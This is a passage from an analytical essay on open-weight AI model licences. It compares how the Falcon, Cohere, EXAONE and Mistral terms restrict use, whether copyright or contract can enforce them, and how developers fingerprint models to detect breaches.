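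The Research License is weakest against this use. Someone who studies dangerous pathogens at home, without seeking profit, could call the work personal research, and no other term prohibits it. A court would probably refuse to treat building a weapon as research, but the licence leaves room to argue that it is.

Another gap is that none of these texts requires a person to approve an agent's actions, be able to stop it, or even know what it is doing. A researcher may leave an agent sorting her files all night. The terms matter only when the agent does something forbidden, and they differ in how they treat an owner who meant no harm. If a student tells an agent to promote a theatre and it invents glowing reviews, it generates the "false reviews" that Cohere forbids. TII's ban on false information applies only if somebody had "the purpose of harming others", and the student had no such purpose.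 LG's clause does not require a harmful purpose. LG also requires "all reasonable measures to prevent misuse or abuse", which is the closest any of the four developers comes to requiring supervision, although "misuse" more naturally describes what people do.

### Uses, not abilities

The licences regulate what people do with a model, but do not limit how capable it may become or how independently it may act. A user who trains Falcon to plan better, connects it to a bank account and lets it run for months has not yet broken any term of TII's licence. LG's licence expressly lets researchers alter the model "to explore its capabilities and performance".

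The newest releases do not change this. LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 is under Apache 2.0, which has no behavioural-use clause. Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, on 29 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, describes its licence as an adapted MIT text with a commercial limit: use is free unless someone sells hosting of the model. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* promotes the model for "agentic coding and cybersecurity".

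A licence could include rules on autonomy. According to Klyman, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs forbade customers to post its model's text "without human intervention" where more than 100 people might see it. Contractor and colleagues suggested that the licence for an image-recognition model could restrict the model's use in autonomous agents, because it made mistakes in poor light. Both rules restrict how people use a model, and neither stops anyone from building a more capable system.

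### Are the clauses too vague?

The licence for JSON, a common data format, required people to use the software "for Good, not Evil". Contractor and colleagues mention it as a warning, because most users can persuade themselves that they are not doing evil. Critics can likewise object that any clause that depends on a moral word leaves honest users unsure what it requires and lets dishonest ones interpret it to suit themselves.

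Read literally, LG's ethical clause forbids some useful research. Suppose a researcher uses EXAONE to find errors in a charity's accounts and publishes them. If donors then leave, she has caused financial harm to the charity and probably emotional harm to its director. TII's policy is similarly broad. Its term "disparage" covers a harsh review of a bad restaurant, and "living beings" includes garden pests such as slugs.

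Contractor and colleagues propose forbidding specific conduct instead of evil in general, and using standard wording. They recommend a shared collection of clauses that developers could choose from, so that users would learn what each one means. They compare this with open-source software, where hundreds of licences exist but a few are popular. Not all of their own example clauses are specific. One forbids spreading "untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda", but a political party's rivals may consider its leaflets propaganda. Standard wording has had some success. Klyman found that the policies of BigScience, BigCode and Databricks matched on more than 90% of the prohibitions he checked, while Cohere's and Mistral's were among the least similar to the others.

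Specific wording also leaves gaps. Cohere's detailed list covers biological weapons less clearly than TII's sweeping ban on harming living beings does. Klyman similarly defends general terms, because a ban on illegal content, which all 30 developers impose, covers dangers that nobody thought to list and adapts when the law changes. The best text would probably name the gravest uses and also ban illegal ones. A general ban on "harm" adds less, because many ordinary activities harm somebody.

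Broad wording is a particular problem for safety research. To measure how readily a model writes fake news, a researcher has to prompt it to write some. LG licenses its models only to researchers and teachers, but forbids them to generate "false, misleading, or harmful information", with no exception for tests. Cohere's policy opens by praising open research and "robust assessments of risks", but its prohibitions have no such exception either. According to Klyman, some developers leave these clauses out of research licences for this reason. Mistral's Research License does not hinder safety researchers, though it is also weak against someone misusing a model for work on pathogens.

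### How the terms reach altered models

Suppose a translator trains each model further on Polish legal texts and posts the result online, where a stranger downloads it. The models' developers extend their terms to him in different ways.

TII's Falcon licences use a pass-on clause. The translator must include, as "enforceable provisions", restrictions that incorporate the acceptable use policy in any legal agreement that governs her version. She must also give recipients a copy of TII's licence, and she may add her own terms for her changes. If she meets these requirements, the stranger has a direct agreement with her as well as notice of TII's rules. But every later distributor must do the same, and the chain of agreements ends if a hobbyist posts the file without one.

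Mistral's Research License avoids such a chain for Mistral's own models. Whoever shares one must include a copy of the licence, and Mistral AI then grants permission directly to each recipient, who needs no contract with the person who passed on the file. The translator may distribute her own version on "additional or different terms", although it remains limited to research. She could forbid phishing with it, but she may not restrict what the stranger does with Mistral's original under its own licence. The research limit therefore applies to every recipient, but there is no rule against harm unless someone adds one.

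LG's licence requires less paperwork, because the translator need not write a contract. Users may distribute the model and derivatives "in each case with a copy of this Agreement", and the agreement's opening lines state that anyone who downloads or uses the model accepts it. But the next clause prohibits "external distribution" unless LG Management Development Institute agrees in writing. This most likely covers only distribution that the licence has not already allowed, but a cautious translator might ask LG before posting anything. The sample licence by Contractor and colleagues also relies on an attached copy. It makes users answerable for third parties under their control, which would not include the stranger.

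Cohere's policy applies to derivatives too, and forbids users to "allow others" to use them for prohibited purposes. It does not specify whether leaving the translator's version online after she learns of the phishing counts as allowing it.

The terms also differ in how they treat a model's outputs. TII forbids using outputs to create other works for a prohibited purpose. LG's commercial ban mentions outputs, but its unlawful and ethical use clauses mention only the model and its derivatives. If one person generates a false news story with EXAONE and another spreads it, the first has breached the ethical use clause, but the second may not have. Whether any of these terms legally binds someone who never agreed to them is a separate question.

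### Rules that change after the download

The Falcon licences from Falcon 180B onwards give users a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" permission. They also require users to comply "at all times" with the latest version of the acceptable use policy on TII's website, and TII tells users to monitor that page. TII can therefore change the conditions of use even though it can't withdraw the permission.

If people find a new way to misuse Falcon, TII can forbid it, at least on paper, even for copies already on private disks. A fixed list would cover only the dangers that TII foresaw at release.

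That flexibility leaves users uncertain. A clinic might build an appointment service on Falcon and find two years later that a new line in the policy forbids medical uses. It would then have to replace the model or breach the licence. The licence does not provide a notice period or limit changes to serious harms. In *Falcon 40B license vs 180B*, a discussion on Hugging Face, one user feared that TII could wait until a business succeeded, add one line to the policy and put it "out of business". This fear is speculative, but nothing in the licence rules it out. The pass-on clause also creates a difficulty for distributors. If the translator copies the four current rules into her agreement, it will be out of date when TII adds a fifth, so she would do better to refer to the web page.

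LG reserves more power than TII does. It may amend the whole agreement at any time by posting a new version, and anyone who keeps using the model accepts the change. Mistral's Research License has no such term, and Mistral AI may end it only if the user breaches it or sues over rights in the model. A developer could also hold users to the policy in force when they downloaded the model and apply new rules only to later models. The clinic would then know which rules applied to it, but copies already downloaded would stay under the old rules.

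## Whether the terms bind users in law

A developer can try to enforce these terms through copyright, contract, or both. Copyright applies even to people who never agreed to the terms, but only if the weights can be copyrighted. A contract doesn't depend on that, but it binds only people who agreed to it. As of early December 2026, no court seems to have ruled on a licence for open weights, so lawyers have to reason from cases about software, databases and websites.

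### Can anyone own model weights?

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that US copyright law probably does not protect weights, partly because copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office refuses to register material that a machine made without creative input from a person, and in 2023 it compared a prompt to "instructions to a commissioned artist". Someone who asks a chatbot for a poem in Shakespeare's style, for example, does not choose the rhymes. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to training. Engineers choose the data and the method, but a program then adjusts billions of numbers automatically, so nobody at TII decided that a particular weight in Falcon should be 0.1 rather than 0.2.

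Their other reason is that weights are functional. US copyright excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation, however someone writes them down. Training sets the weights to values that make the model's predictions more accurate, so they are more like machine settings than the words of a story.

Lawyers elsewhere have similar doubts. The Austrian law firm Schoenherr explains in *Licences for local AI models* (2025) that copyright protects software only where technical requirements left the programmer some creative freedom. A developer chooses the number and arrangement of a model's artificial neurons, but technical needs narrow that choice, and the training program sets the weights. Henderson and Lemley also cite scholars who found comparable problems in Canadian and EU law, which would affect Cohere and Mistral in their home jurisdictions.

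Developers have several possible replies, and a good one is to compare weights with object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), a US appeals court held that copying object code can infringe copyright even though people can't easily read it. In most of the cases that denied protection to functional parts of software, the defendant had copied one element, such as an interface, and written the rest, whereas someone who downloads a model copies the whole file. TII builds this comparison into its Falcon 2 licence, which classes a trained model as "Object" form and training datasets as "Source" form.

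Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is translated from source code a programmer wrote, but the weights have no human-written version. The training data can't easily count as that version, because other people wrote most of it. TII's definitions don't help much either, since a licence can't create a copyright that the law does not recognise.

A developer could also point to its staff's creative choices. Suppose a team writes 5,000 sample conversations to give its chatbot a warm, slightly dry manner, and rejects dozens of versions before settling on one. In 1884 the US Supreme Court held that a photographer was the author of a portrait because he had arranged the pose, costume and light, even though the camera recorded the image. The team might claim to have arranged its model in the same way. Henderson and Lemley consider people's influence over weights to be at least as indirect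 as a prompt's influence over a picture. That seems right for a model trained on a large part of the internet, but less certain for one that a small team shaped by hand. Even then, copyright might protect the conversations but not the weights.

The choice of training data is another possible basis for copyright in the weights. US law protects a compilation if someone selected or arranged its contents creatively, but the Supreme Court held in *Feist* (1991) that an ordinary telephone directory fails that test. Many developers start with Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, and filter it automatically. Henderson and Lemley doubt that taking everything available is creative enough. A more careful selection might qualify, but the weights don't reproduce it in any recognisable way, and some documents influence a model far more than others.

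A developer might instead train its model to memorise a poem whose copyright it owns, so that anyone who copies the weights also copies the poem. Henderson and Lemley find this technically dubious. Arguing in court that the weights contain the poem would also be awkward, because authors who sue AI companies make the same claim about their books. The developer could more easily claim copyright in the software that runs the model, but users can replace that software with other programs that read the same weights.

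The EU has a separate right for databases, which Cohere's licence expressly covers. The Database Directive of 1996 grants it for a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents, and doesn't require creativity. Model weights may not qualify, even if they cost millions to train. The directive defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually, and one weight out of 11 billion means nothing by itself. The EU's Court of Justice also held in 2004, in a case about horse-racing data, that money spent creating data does not count, unlike money spent collecting data that already exists. This is a problem for a claim over weights because training creates them. The right generally belongs only to makers based in the EU, so Mistral is the only one of the four with an obvious claim to it.

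Trade secret law does not protect the weights once they are public. Schoenherr points out that the owner of a closed model has an effective monopoly without any intellectual property right, because nobody else has the file. A developer that publishes the file gives up that monopoly, although it can keep its training code and data secret.

Henderson and Lemley therefore have the better argument on most large models, but a court could still disagree. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) share their doubts about copyright in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, but note that there is "no settled precedent". *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes the use of open-source licences for weights as actively debated.

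### Whether weights contain other people's works

Courts have begun to rule on the related question of whether a model's weights contain copies of the works in its training data. In November 2025 a London court ruled on a claim by Getty Images, a picture agency, that Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports that Justice Smith found that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and were purely the product of patterns learned in training.

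A Munich court ruled differently the same month. GEMA, a German collecting society for songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich*, the court held that storing lyrics in a model counts as reproducing them under German copyright law. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* describes the two rulings as directly contradictory.

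The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. Suno argued that its weights reflected only mathematically learned patterns. The court found that some versions of the model had memorised six well-known songs, and that keeping those versions on German servers infringed copyright, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026).

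These rulings may change. The Suno judgment was not final when the court announced it, and the OpenAI case was then under appeal. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025 (Tobitt, 2025). The judge who granted it said no court had previously considered what "infringing copy" means for an AI model, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*.

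The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, may not settle the matter soon either. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the court, examined a Hungarian publisher's complaint about Google's Gemini chatbot. He advised the court to leave aside the questions about training because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He still discussed them, including the status of the trained model, but warned that some of his views on these hypothetical questions were provisional.

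None of these cases decides whether the developer owns the weights. If a model contains a song, the songwriter may have a claim, but that does not make the developer an author. If a model contains no copies, its weights may or may not be original. Justice Smith's description of weights as a product of training fits Henderson and Lemley's view, but she was deciding whether Stable Diffusion infringed Getty's rights, not whether Stability AI had any rights of its own.

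The rulings do affect how much a licence can permit. If an EXAONE model had memorised a song, LG could not give users permission to copy the song. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that downloading weights that contain a protected work would make a new infringing copy. It also notes that the US Copyright Office treats anything contained in weights as a fixed copy, without citing a case. All four developers disclaim any promise that their models infringe nobody's rights. LG Management Development Institute and Mistral AI also require users to cover claims against the developer that arise from the users' activities.

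### What copyright could enforce

If a court decides that copyright protects weights, the developer could rely on a series of cases about open-source software. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a programmer published free software for controlling model trains, on the condition that anyone who reused it gave credit and marked their changes. A competitor used his files without doing so. The US appeals court held that these terms were "enforceable copyright conditions", so the competitor could be liable for copyright infringement, not just for breach of contract.

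French courts reached a similar position in a dispute between the telecoms company Orange and Entr'ouvert, a small software firm. Orange had used Entr'ouvert's program Lasso in a project for the French state without following the program's open-source licence. The lower courts treated this as a contract dispute. France's highest civil court rejected that approach in 2022, and in February 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal held Orange liable for copyright infringement.

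In both cases, though, people had written the software, and the terms concerned how others copied and shared it. A ban on harmful uses is harder to enforce through copyright. US law distinguishes conditions, which limit the permission to copy, from covenants, which are promises about something else. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another appeals court held that a ban on bots (automated players) in the online game World of Warcraft was a covenant because it had too little connection with copying. A player who used a bot therefore broke a promise but did not infringe copyright.

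Someone who downloads Falcon properly and later writes phishing emails with it is in much the same position. TII could argue that he copies the weights into his computer's memory each time he runs the model, and that it allowed this only for acceptable uses. But World of Warcraft players also copied the game into memory, and the court worried that if that were enough, a company could turn any behaviour it disliked into infringement. A non-commercial clause is more likely to support an infringement claim. Cohere permits people to reproduce and share its models only for non-commercial purposes, so a company that copies one to sell it exceeds its permission to copy.

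### Clicking "accept" and finding a copy

If copyright does not protect weights, the developer needs a contract. A contract is easiest to prove when the user has clicked to accept the terms. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta and Stability AI require such a click before people can download certain models from their official pages. Most US courts enforce online terms even without a click, as long as the site made the terms reasonably conspicuous.

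A link to licence terms may not be enough to bind users if they can easily miss it. Chae and colleagues cite *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), in which people had clicked a button to download free software without scrolling down to where the page mentioned the licence terms. The court held that they had not agreed to those terms. A similar problem can arise with acceptable use policies, because users have little reason to know about a policy that a developer publishes on its own website but doesn't mention on the download page. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 85% had an explicit licence but only about 21% had an acceptable use policy.

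The developer also has to prove that the user agreed to the terms. Schoenherr makes this point about Austrian law and adds that the user has very little reason to help. A download record with a name and date would make this much easier, but a developer who releases the file publicly without requiring a login has much less evidence.

Suppose a student accepts LG Management Development Institute's terms, then posts the EXAONE weights on a file-sharing network without the licence, and a stranger downloads them. LG treats downloading or using the model as acceptance, and Mistral AI applies its Research License "regardless of the source" of the copy. These clauses are circular if the stranger has never seen them, because he can't agree to a licence by using a file unless he knows, or should know, that the licence comes with it.

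If a user finds the licence in the same folder as the model and reads it, a court might treat his decision to use the model as agreement. But Henderson and Lemley say that people often re-upload models with the licence changed or missing, and they found a third-party website that offered access to Stable Diffusion with no terms on the page. Someone who receives a merged model under a new name may not know that it contains EXAONE.

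Some courts have allowed contract terms attached to a particular object or piece of software to bind its next owner. This approach suits weights better than outputs, because a licence can be passed on with the file. Henderson and Lemley are still sceptical, because courts dislike such restrictions and there may be no property right in weights for them to attach to.

LG could sue the student, who broke his own agreement by leaving out the licence. But he probably has little money, and winning would not oblige the stranger to do anything. If the student had included the licence, LG might not have a claim against him either, because the licence lets users distribute the model if they include a copy of it. Other US laws offer little help. For example, the ban on breaking digital locks is unlikely to apply to a file that its owner has given to the public.

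### When US copyright law overrides a contract

Even a clear agreement may be unenforceable in the United States, where contract law is mostly state law and copyright law is federal. Federal law overrides a state-law claim that would give somebody roughly the same rights as copyright. This rule, called preemption, prevents people from using state law to extend copyright beyond the limits Congress set.

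Courts usually ask whether the state-law claim has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. In *ProCD*, Judge Easterbrook treated the agreement itself as enough, because a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the parties to it. Henderson and Lemley report that many courts follow this approach, under which copyright law almost never overrides a contract.

The federal appeals court in New York took a stricter view in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions and displaying them in search results. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it relied on its terms of service. The court dismissed the claim because Genius was trying to control copying, which copyright law governs. On that view, a promise not to copy is too similar to copyright to be enforced.

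Preemption can also apply to things that copyright does not protect, as the appeals court for Ohio and neighbouring states has said. Congress deliberately left facts and ideas free for everyone, and a private company could undo that choice if it could restrict them by contract. Licence terms for weights might therefore be preempted even if copyright does not protect the weights. Courts disagree here too. The appeals court in Atlanta once held that a claim about stolen ideas survived because ideas are entirely outside copyright. Henderson and Lemley hope that other courts will ignore the decision.

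Under a separate form of the doctrine, courts consider whether a contract would defeat the purposes of copyright law. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the social network X sued a company that had collected and sold its users' public posts, which X did not own. Judge Alsup, in California, held that X was using contract claims to create its own private copyright system. He saw less danger in a contract negotiated by two experienced parties than in standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of users. A licence on a public download looks much more like standard terms. The *ProCD* court did not discuss this issue, so even courts that follow its decision could adopt Alsup's reasoning.

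Of the developers' terms, LG's ban on developing competing models is the most vulnerable to these doctrines, because it restricts what people may create from the model and its outputs, much as Genius tried to restrict the use of its transcriptions. LG would also have trouble if it relied on copyright instead. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a US court refused to enforce a software copyright because the owner's licence barred customers from developing competing products for 99 years.

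Courts that follow *ProCD*, which enforced a non-commercial clause, would almost certainly uphold one. Elsewhere the outcome is less clear. Henderson and Lemley note that courts usually uphold a promise to pay, and a non-commercial clause resembles one if businesses can buy permission. But the clause also excludes anyone the developer refuses to sell to, so a court might see it as control over copying. TII's old royalty on Falcon was an actual promise to pay, so it was probably safer than Cohere's non-commercial restriction.

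Clauses against harm are more likely to bind users than some other licence terms. A ban on impersonating people, for example, protects their privacy and reputation, which copyright law does not try to do. LG's ban on infringing other people's intellectual property is an exception. Henderson and Lemley criticise a similar term from the image generator Midjourney because it would let a company sue its users over copyrights that others own.

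The best wording therefore depends on the type of claim. A non-commercial limit is stronger in a copyright case because it can restrict the permission to copy, while a ban on fraud is stronger in a US contract case because it has little to do with copying.

### How the four texts compare

The developers rely on copyright and contract to different degrees, as the table shows.

| Licence | What it grants | How a user accepts | How it ends | Law and forum |
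|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere, non-commercial licence with addendum | Copyright and similar rights | By exercising those rights | Automatically on breach; restored if the user corrects it within 30 days of discovery | None named |
| TII, Falcon 2 | Copyright and patent rights | No clause | No general clause | None named |
| LG, EXAONE 1.2-NC | Access, use, changes and distribution | By downloading, installing, copying or using | On notice from LG; the user must destroy all copies | Korean law; arbitration in Seoul |
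| Mistral, Research License | Use, copying, changes and distribution | By accessing, using, changing or distributing | By Mistral after a breach; the user must delete all copies | French law; Paris courts |

Cohere's licence may restrict very little if copyright and similar rights do not cover model weights. It grants only those rights, where they apply to the user's activity. Under section 8, the licence does not limit or impose conditions on any use that people could lawfully make without its permission. Creative Commons wrote this into its standard licences so that nobody could use them to take away existing freedoms, such as quoting a book in a review. If the weights are unprotected, a company needs no permission to copy them, and section 8 seems to free it from the non-commercial limit as well.

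Cohere's licence also provides that, to the extent it may be interpreted as a contract, users receive the licensed rights in return for accepting its terms. But users accept by "exercising the Licensed Rights", and if copyright doesn't protect the model weights, there may be no such rights to exercise. Someone who downloads the weights would then have neither accepted the terms nor received any legal right.

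The addendum on acceptable use probably does not bind a user who needs no licence. It makes the licence under section 2 "subject to" the policy, and such a user can ignore a condition on the licence. Cohere also defines the licence as including the addendum, so section 8 covers both. A court might still disagree, because the addendum opens with "in addition to", which could suggest a separate duty. It might also prefer Cohere's specific rules against fraud and violence to section 8, a general clause that Creative Commons wrote for books and photographs.

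Cohere could fix the problem with a separate agreement on the download page, in which users promise to follow the policy in exchange for access to the file. That promise would not depend on copyright. The licence allows this because section 7 treats any other agreement about the model as independent. But the separate agreement would not bind someone who got the model from a friend.

TII's Falcon 2 licence depends on copyright almost as heavily. It describes the model as a "work of authorship" and grants a copyright licence that is "irrevocable" but also "subject to the terms and conditions". TII can therefore argue that someone who breaks a condition never had permission for that act.

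This argument works better for some terms than for others. Users may distribute Falcon "provided that" they meet a list of conditions, including passing on the acceptable use policy. That wording closely resembles the conditions in *Jacobsen*. The rule about a user's own behaviour is in a different section and requires use to comply with the policy, so a court could see it as a promise. TII would then need a contract, but the licence has no clause explaining how users accept its terms.

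The pass-on clause partly solves this problem. Someone who uses a translator's modified version of Falcon to commit fraud breaks his agreement with the translator. But TII is not a party to that agreement and may not be able to sue for the breach, and the translator may have no interest in suing.

The EXAONE licence, from LG Management Development Institute, is the one most clearly written as a contract. LG calls it "a binding legal agreement" and restricts use of "the Model" whether or not copyright protects it. LG also claims to own every modified version. That claim might bind someone who accepts the terms, but it has little force against anyone else if nobody can own weights. The termination clause is unclear. LG may end the agreement "at any time, with or without cause", but the same sentence also mentions a breach by the user. LG may therefore need a breach to terminate at all, or only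 to terminate without warning. LG describes the permission as "revocable", which supports the second reading. Either way, LG has to find the user before it can give notice, and must then rely on a written statement that he has destroyed his copies.

Mistral AI's Research License also uses both copyright and contract. Mistral's newer "modified MIT" terms are closer to a bare permission, which companies lose if their revenue is above a threshold. If copyright does not protect the weights, a bank above that threshold can argue that it never needed permission.

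Under LG's licence, a single arbitrator in Seoul would hear the case in English. Arbitration makes it easier for LG to enforce a win abroad, because most countries have joined a 1958 convention that requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards. LG could win in Seoul and collect from a company in Brazil. A Paris judgment is easy to enforce within the EU but can be harder to enforce elsewhere. Both clauses depend on agreement, however, so someone who never accepted the licence can object to arbitrating in Seoul or appearing in Paris.

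Choosing a country's law also does not settle who owns the weights. Courts generally judge copyright infringement by the law of the country where the copying happened. Reed Smith reports that the Munich court did this in the Suno case, applying US law to training in the United States. If an American company breaks Mistral's Research License, French law may therefore govern the contract while US law decides whether copying the weights infringed copyright. US preemption rules concern state-law claims, so they might not defeat a French contract claim, although an American court could be reluctant to enforce one with the same effect. If the company got its copy from a file-sharing site and never saw Mistral's terms, Mistral would probably have only the copyright claim under US law, the law on which Henderson and Lemley are most doubtful.

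## Finding breaches and acting on them

A developer can bring a legal claim only once it learns that someone has broken its terms. A company that hosts its own model can search its records, but a developer that has published the weights depends on traces that users leave in public. These traces can show which model a product contains, but rarely what people do with a model on their own machines. The few public responses to breaches so far have been takedown notices and statements on social media.

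### Traces that users leave

If a software company sold a writing assistant that secretly ran on one of LG's non-commercial EXAONE models, LG could find out in several ways.

| Method | What it needs | How a user can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Model name in network traffic | A customer who inspects what her own computer sends and receives | Rename the model, or keep its name on the server |
| Matching tokenizer | The tokenizer file, or token counts from the service | Replace the tokenizer, which means retraining the model |
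| Fingerprint of outputs | The chance to send the suspect model many prompts | Give no outsider access |
| Fingerprint of weights | The suspect model's file | Never publish it |
| Scan of repositories | A public page or program that names the model | Leave the name out |
| Whistleblower | An insider who knows the facts and the licence | Work alone |

Model names appear in network traffic because programs usually include the model's name when they send it a request, and companies forget to change the name. Finding it takes no special skill, but a careful company can change it in a few minutes.

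A tokenizer splits text into the units, called tokens, that a language model processes. Developers choose their own sets of tokens, so two models that split a page of unusual words identically are probably related. Many services charge by the token and report the count, which lets an outsider make a rough comparison without seeing the tokenizer. A match is not proof, though, because anyone can copy a tokenizer without copying the model, and developers often use the same tokenizer for several models. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, tried to identify the parent of a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A guess based on tokenizer and size pointed to the general version of Qwen, but the true parent was a version specialised in mathematics.

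Scanning repositories takes little effort because much of the evidence is public. Hugging Face pages often list the model a derivative came from, so a script can look for EXAONE derivatives with the wrong licence label. LG also requires derivatives' names to begin with "EXAONE", which makes the ones that comply easier to find.

A whistleblower can reveal what a model is being used for, which the other methods can't. If an insurer's staff use EXAONE to answer customers' letters, perhaps no outsider will ever deal with the model directly, but any of the staff could tell LG. That person would have to know which model it is, realise that the licence forbids the use and be willing to risk their job.

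If the download is gated, LG can also check the list of people who accepted the terms. Finding the writing company's chief engineer on it would support a suspicion, but the list doesn't show what anybody did with the file afterwards.

### What fingerprints can establish

A fingerprint is a statistical pattern that can identify a model under another name. Researchers have published several new fingerprinting methods in 2026, and the practical difference between them is how much access they need to the suspect model.

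The method that Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, propose needs only the ability to ask questions. Comparing answers directly works badly, because a model picks among likely tokens at random and so words its answer differently each time. The underlying probabilities are more stable. The developer therefore sends the suspect a set of prompts and feeds each answer into its own model and into a few unrelated reference models. Each of these models assigns a probability to every successive token in the answer. A small neural network turns the resulting table of numbers into a compact pattern, and the developer compares that pattern with the typical pattern of its own model:

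score = p × s

Here s is the similarity between the suspect model and the developer's model, and p is the share assigned to the developer's model when it and the reference models are compared for the closest match to the suspect. If the suspect resembles a reference model just as much, p is at most one half, which cuts the score by at least half. This helps protect unrelated models from being flagged merely because they write in a common style.

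Yang and colleagues tested this on models they had fine-tuned, merged, compressed or given new instructions. They set the threshold so that the method would wrongly flag 3% of unrelated models. It then detected 54% of the modified versions of Llama 3.1 8B, 87% for Mistral 7B, about 90% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and all of them for Qwen2.5 7B. An older method called TRAP did better on Llama, detecting 74%.

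A 3% false positive rate is too high for a broad search. Suppose Mistral tests 1,000 writing and coding services, 20 of which run on altered copies of a restricted model. If the method performs as it did on Mistral 7B, it would find about 17 of the 20. It would also flag about 29 of the other 980, so nearly two out of three flagged services would be innocent. The method is more useful for checking a company that Mistral already suspects for another reason.

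Wu and colleagues use a simpler fingerprint. They give each model 250 short prompts about facts, code and similar subjects, and list the model's 20 most probable next tokens. For each prompt, they divide the number of tokens that two models' lists share by the number of distinct tokens across both lists. Two lists that share ten tokens contain 30 distinct tokens, which gives 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33. The similarity score is the average over all the prompts. Their main version reads the tokens from inside the model, shortly before the final step, but a version that used only the top five output tokens, which some hosted services reveal, was nearly as good at grouping related models.

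Across 32 models, unrelated pairs scored 0.22 on average, while fine-tuned models and their documented parents scored 0.39. Models trained on identical data but sharing no weights scored even higher, at 0.48. After a correction for shared vocabulary, the last two figures were almost equal, at 0.33 and 0.35. Each is an average of only three pairs, but a company accused of copying Falcon could still reply that it had trained its own model on much the same public web pages, and its accuser could not use this fingerprint to refute that claim.

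The method also does not reliably identify the exact parent. Wu and colleagues tested it on five DeepSeek models with known parents. It ranked the true parent first once and second, behind a close relative, in the other four cases. When they removed the true parent from the list, the method still ranked a relative first, because it always ranks some candidate first.

Tracing a fine-tuned model to a close relative of the model it was built from may not help a licensor, because closely related models can have different licences. Mistral limits Devstral 2 to smaller companies but lets anyone use Devstral Small 2. A large bank accused of running a fine-tuned Devstral 2 could say that it had started from Devstral Small 2, and Mistral would need evidence that distinguishes the two.

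Access to a model's internals improves the results. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, compared how models' internal states differ between harmful and harmless prompts, a difference that safety training produces. They identified the correct model family for all 76 derivatives they tested, including merged and compressed ones. But a company with something to hide will not hand over its weights, so a developer could use this method mainly on published models, or after a court has ordered the company to produce its weights.

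Developers can also plant a mark in advance, for example by training the model to give a particular answer to a secret question. Yang and colleagues note that this changes the weights and may make the model slightly worse. If the mark survived later training, it would be stronger evidence of a copy's source than a general resemblance.

### Knowing the model but not the use

All these methods identify which model somebody is running. That may be nearly enough to enforce a revenue threshold, since the company's income is often public. Enforcing a ban on harassment or fraud also requires evidence of how the model was used.

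*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes the tools for detecting such breaches as "severely lacking". The admission carries some weight because McDuff and Contractor, another member of the group, had helped to propose behavioural-use licences. The group examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. About 12% of the licensed models had behavioural-use clauses. The group also ran a website that lets people assemble their own licence from standard clauses, and users created more than 300 licences in 14 months. These figures measure how many developers adopt the clauses, but the paper has no figure for how many users obey them, and it argues that new tools are needed to track this.

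Open-source projects find licence breaches through automatic code scans, manual review and community reports. McDuff and colleagues think automatic scanning will work poorly on AI models, because a scan can detect that a program loads Falcon but not that someone is using the program to write false news. They place more hope in public forums where people can report misuse, and suggest that fingerprints and watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in a model's output) could in time help to trace it. They also expect that developers who can't monitor use may try to make the model perform badly in certain areas.

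Reports from the public work best when the victim can see which model is involved. A user of a chatbot that claims to be a doctor may find the model's name on the website, but the target of a phishing email sees only the email and can't tell which model wrote it.

None of the methods in the table can detect private use. Suppose a man runs Falcon on his home computer to write threatening letters to a neighbour. No request leaves the machine, so there is no traffic to inspect. He publishes no model or code, and no colleague knows what he is doing. TII can't send prompts to his copy, and a few hand-edited letters are far less material than a fingerprint test collects. A watermark might survive in the letters, but if the software that runs the model adds it, he can use other software. TII might learn of the breach if the police searched his computer, but by then he would face legal trouble more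 serious than a licence claim.

Companies that host open models for others could report their customers' breaches to the developer, though only if their contract or their own policy gives them a reason to look.

### How licence terms disappear

Users may also break terms they never saw. A team at Queen's University in Canada has tried to measure how often a model's licence is lost when other people use the model in their software. In the first of two audits, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected the licence labels of 364,917 datasets and 1.63 million models. They then took the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub, the main code-sharing website, for Python programs that named them. They checked that the code loaded the model, to exclude programs that mentioned it only in a comment. This left 136,375 repositories, whose licence files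 they scanned.

Restrictive licence terms rarely carried over from models to the software that used them. Only 6.7% of software links from models with non-commercial licences led to a repository with the same type of licence. For licences specific to machine learning, which often contain behavioural-use clauses, the figure was 0.4%. Nearly all the other repositories had permissive licences. Jewitt and colleagues counted 35.5% of all links between a model and a program as violations of the model's licence.

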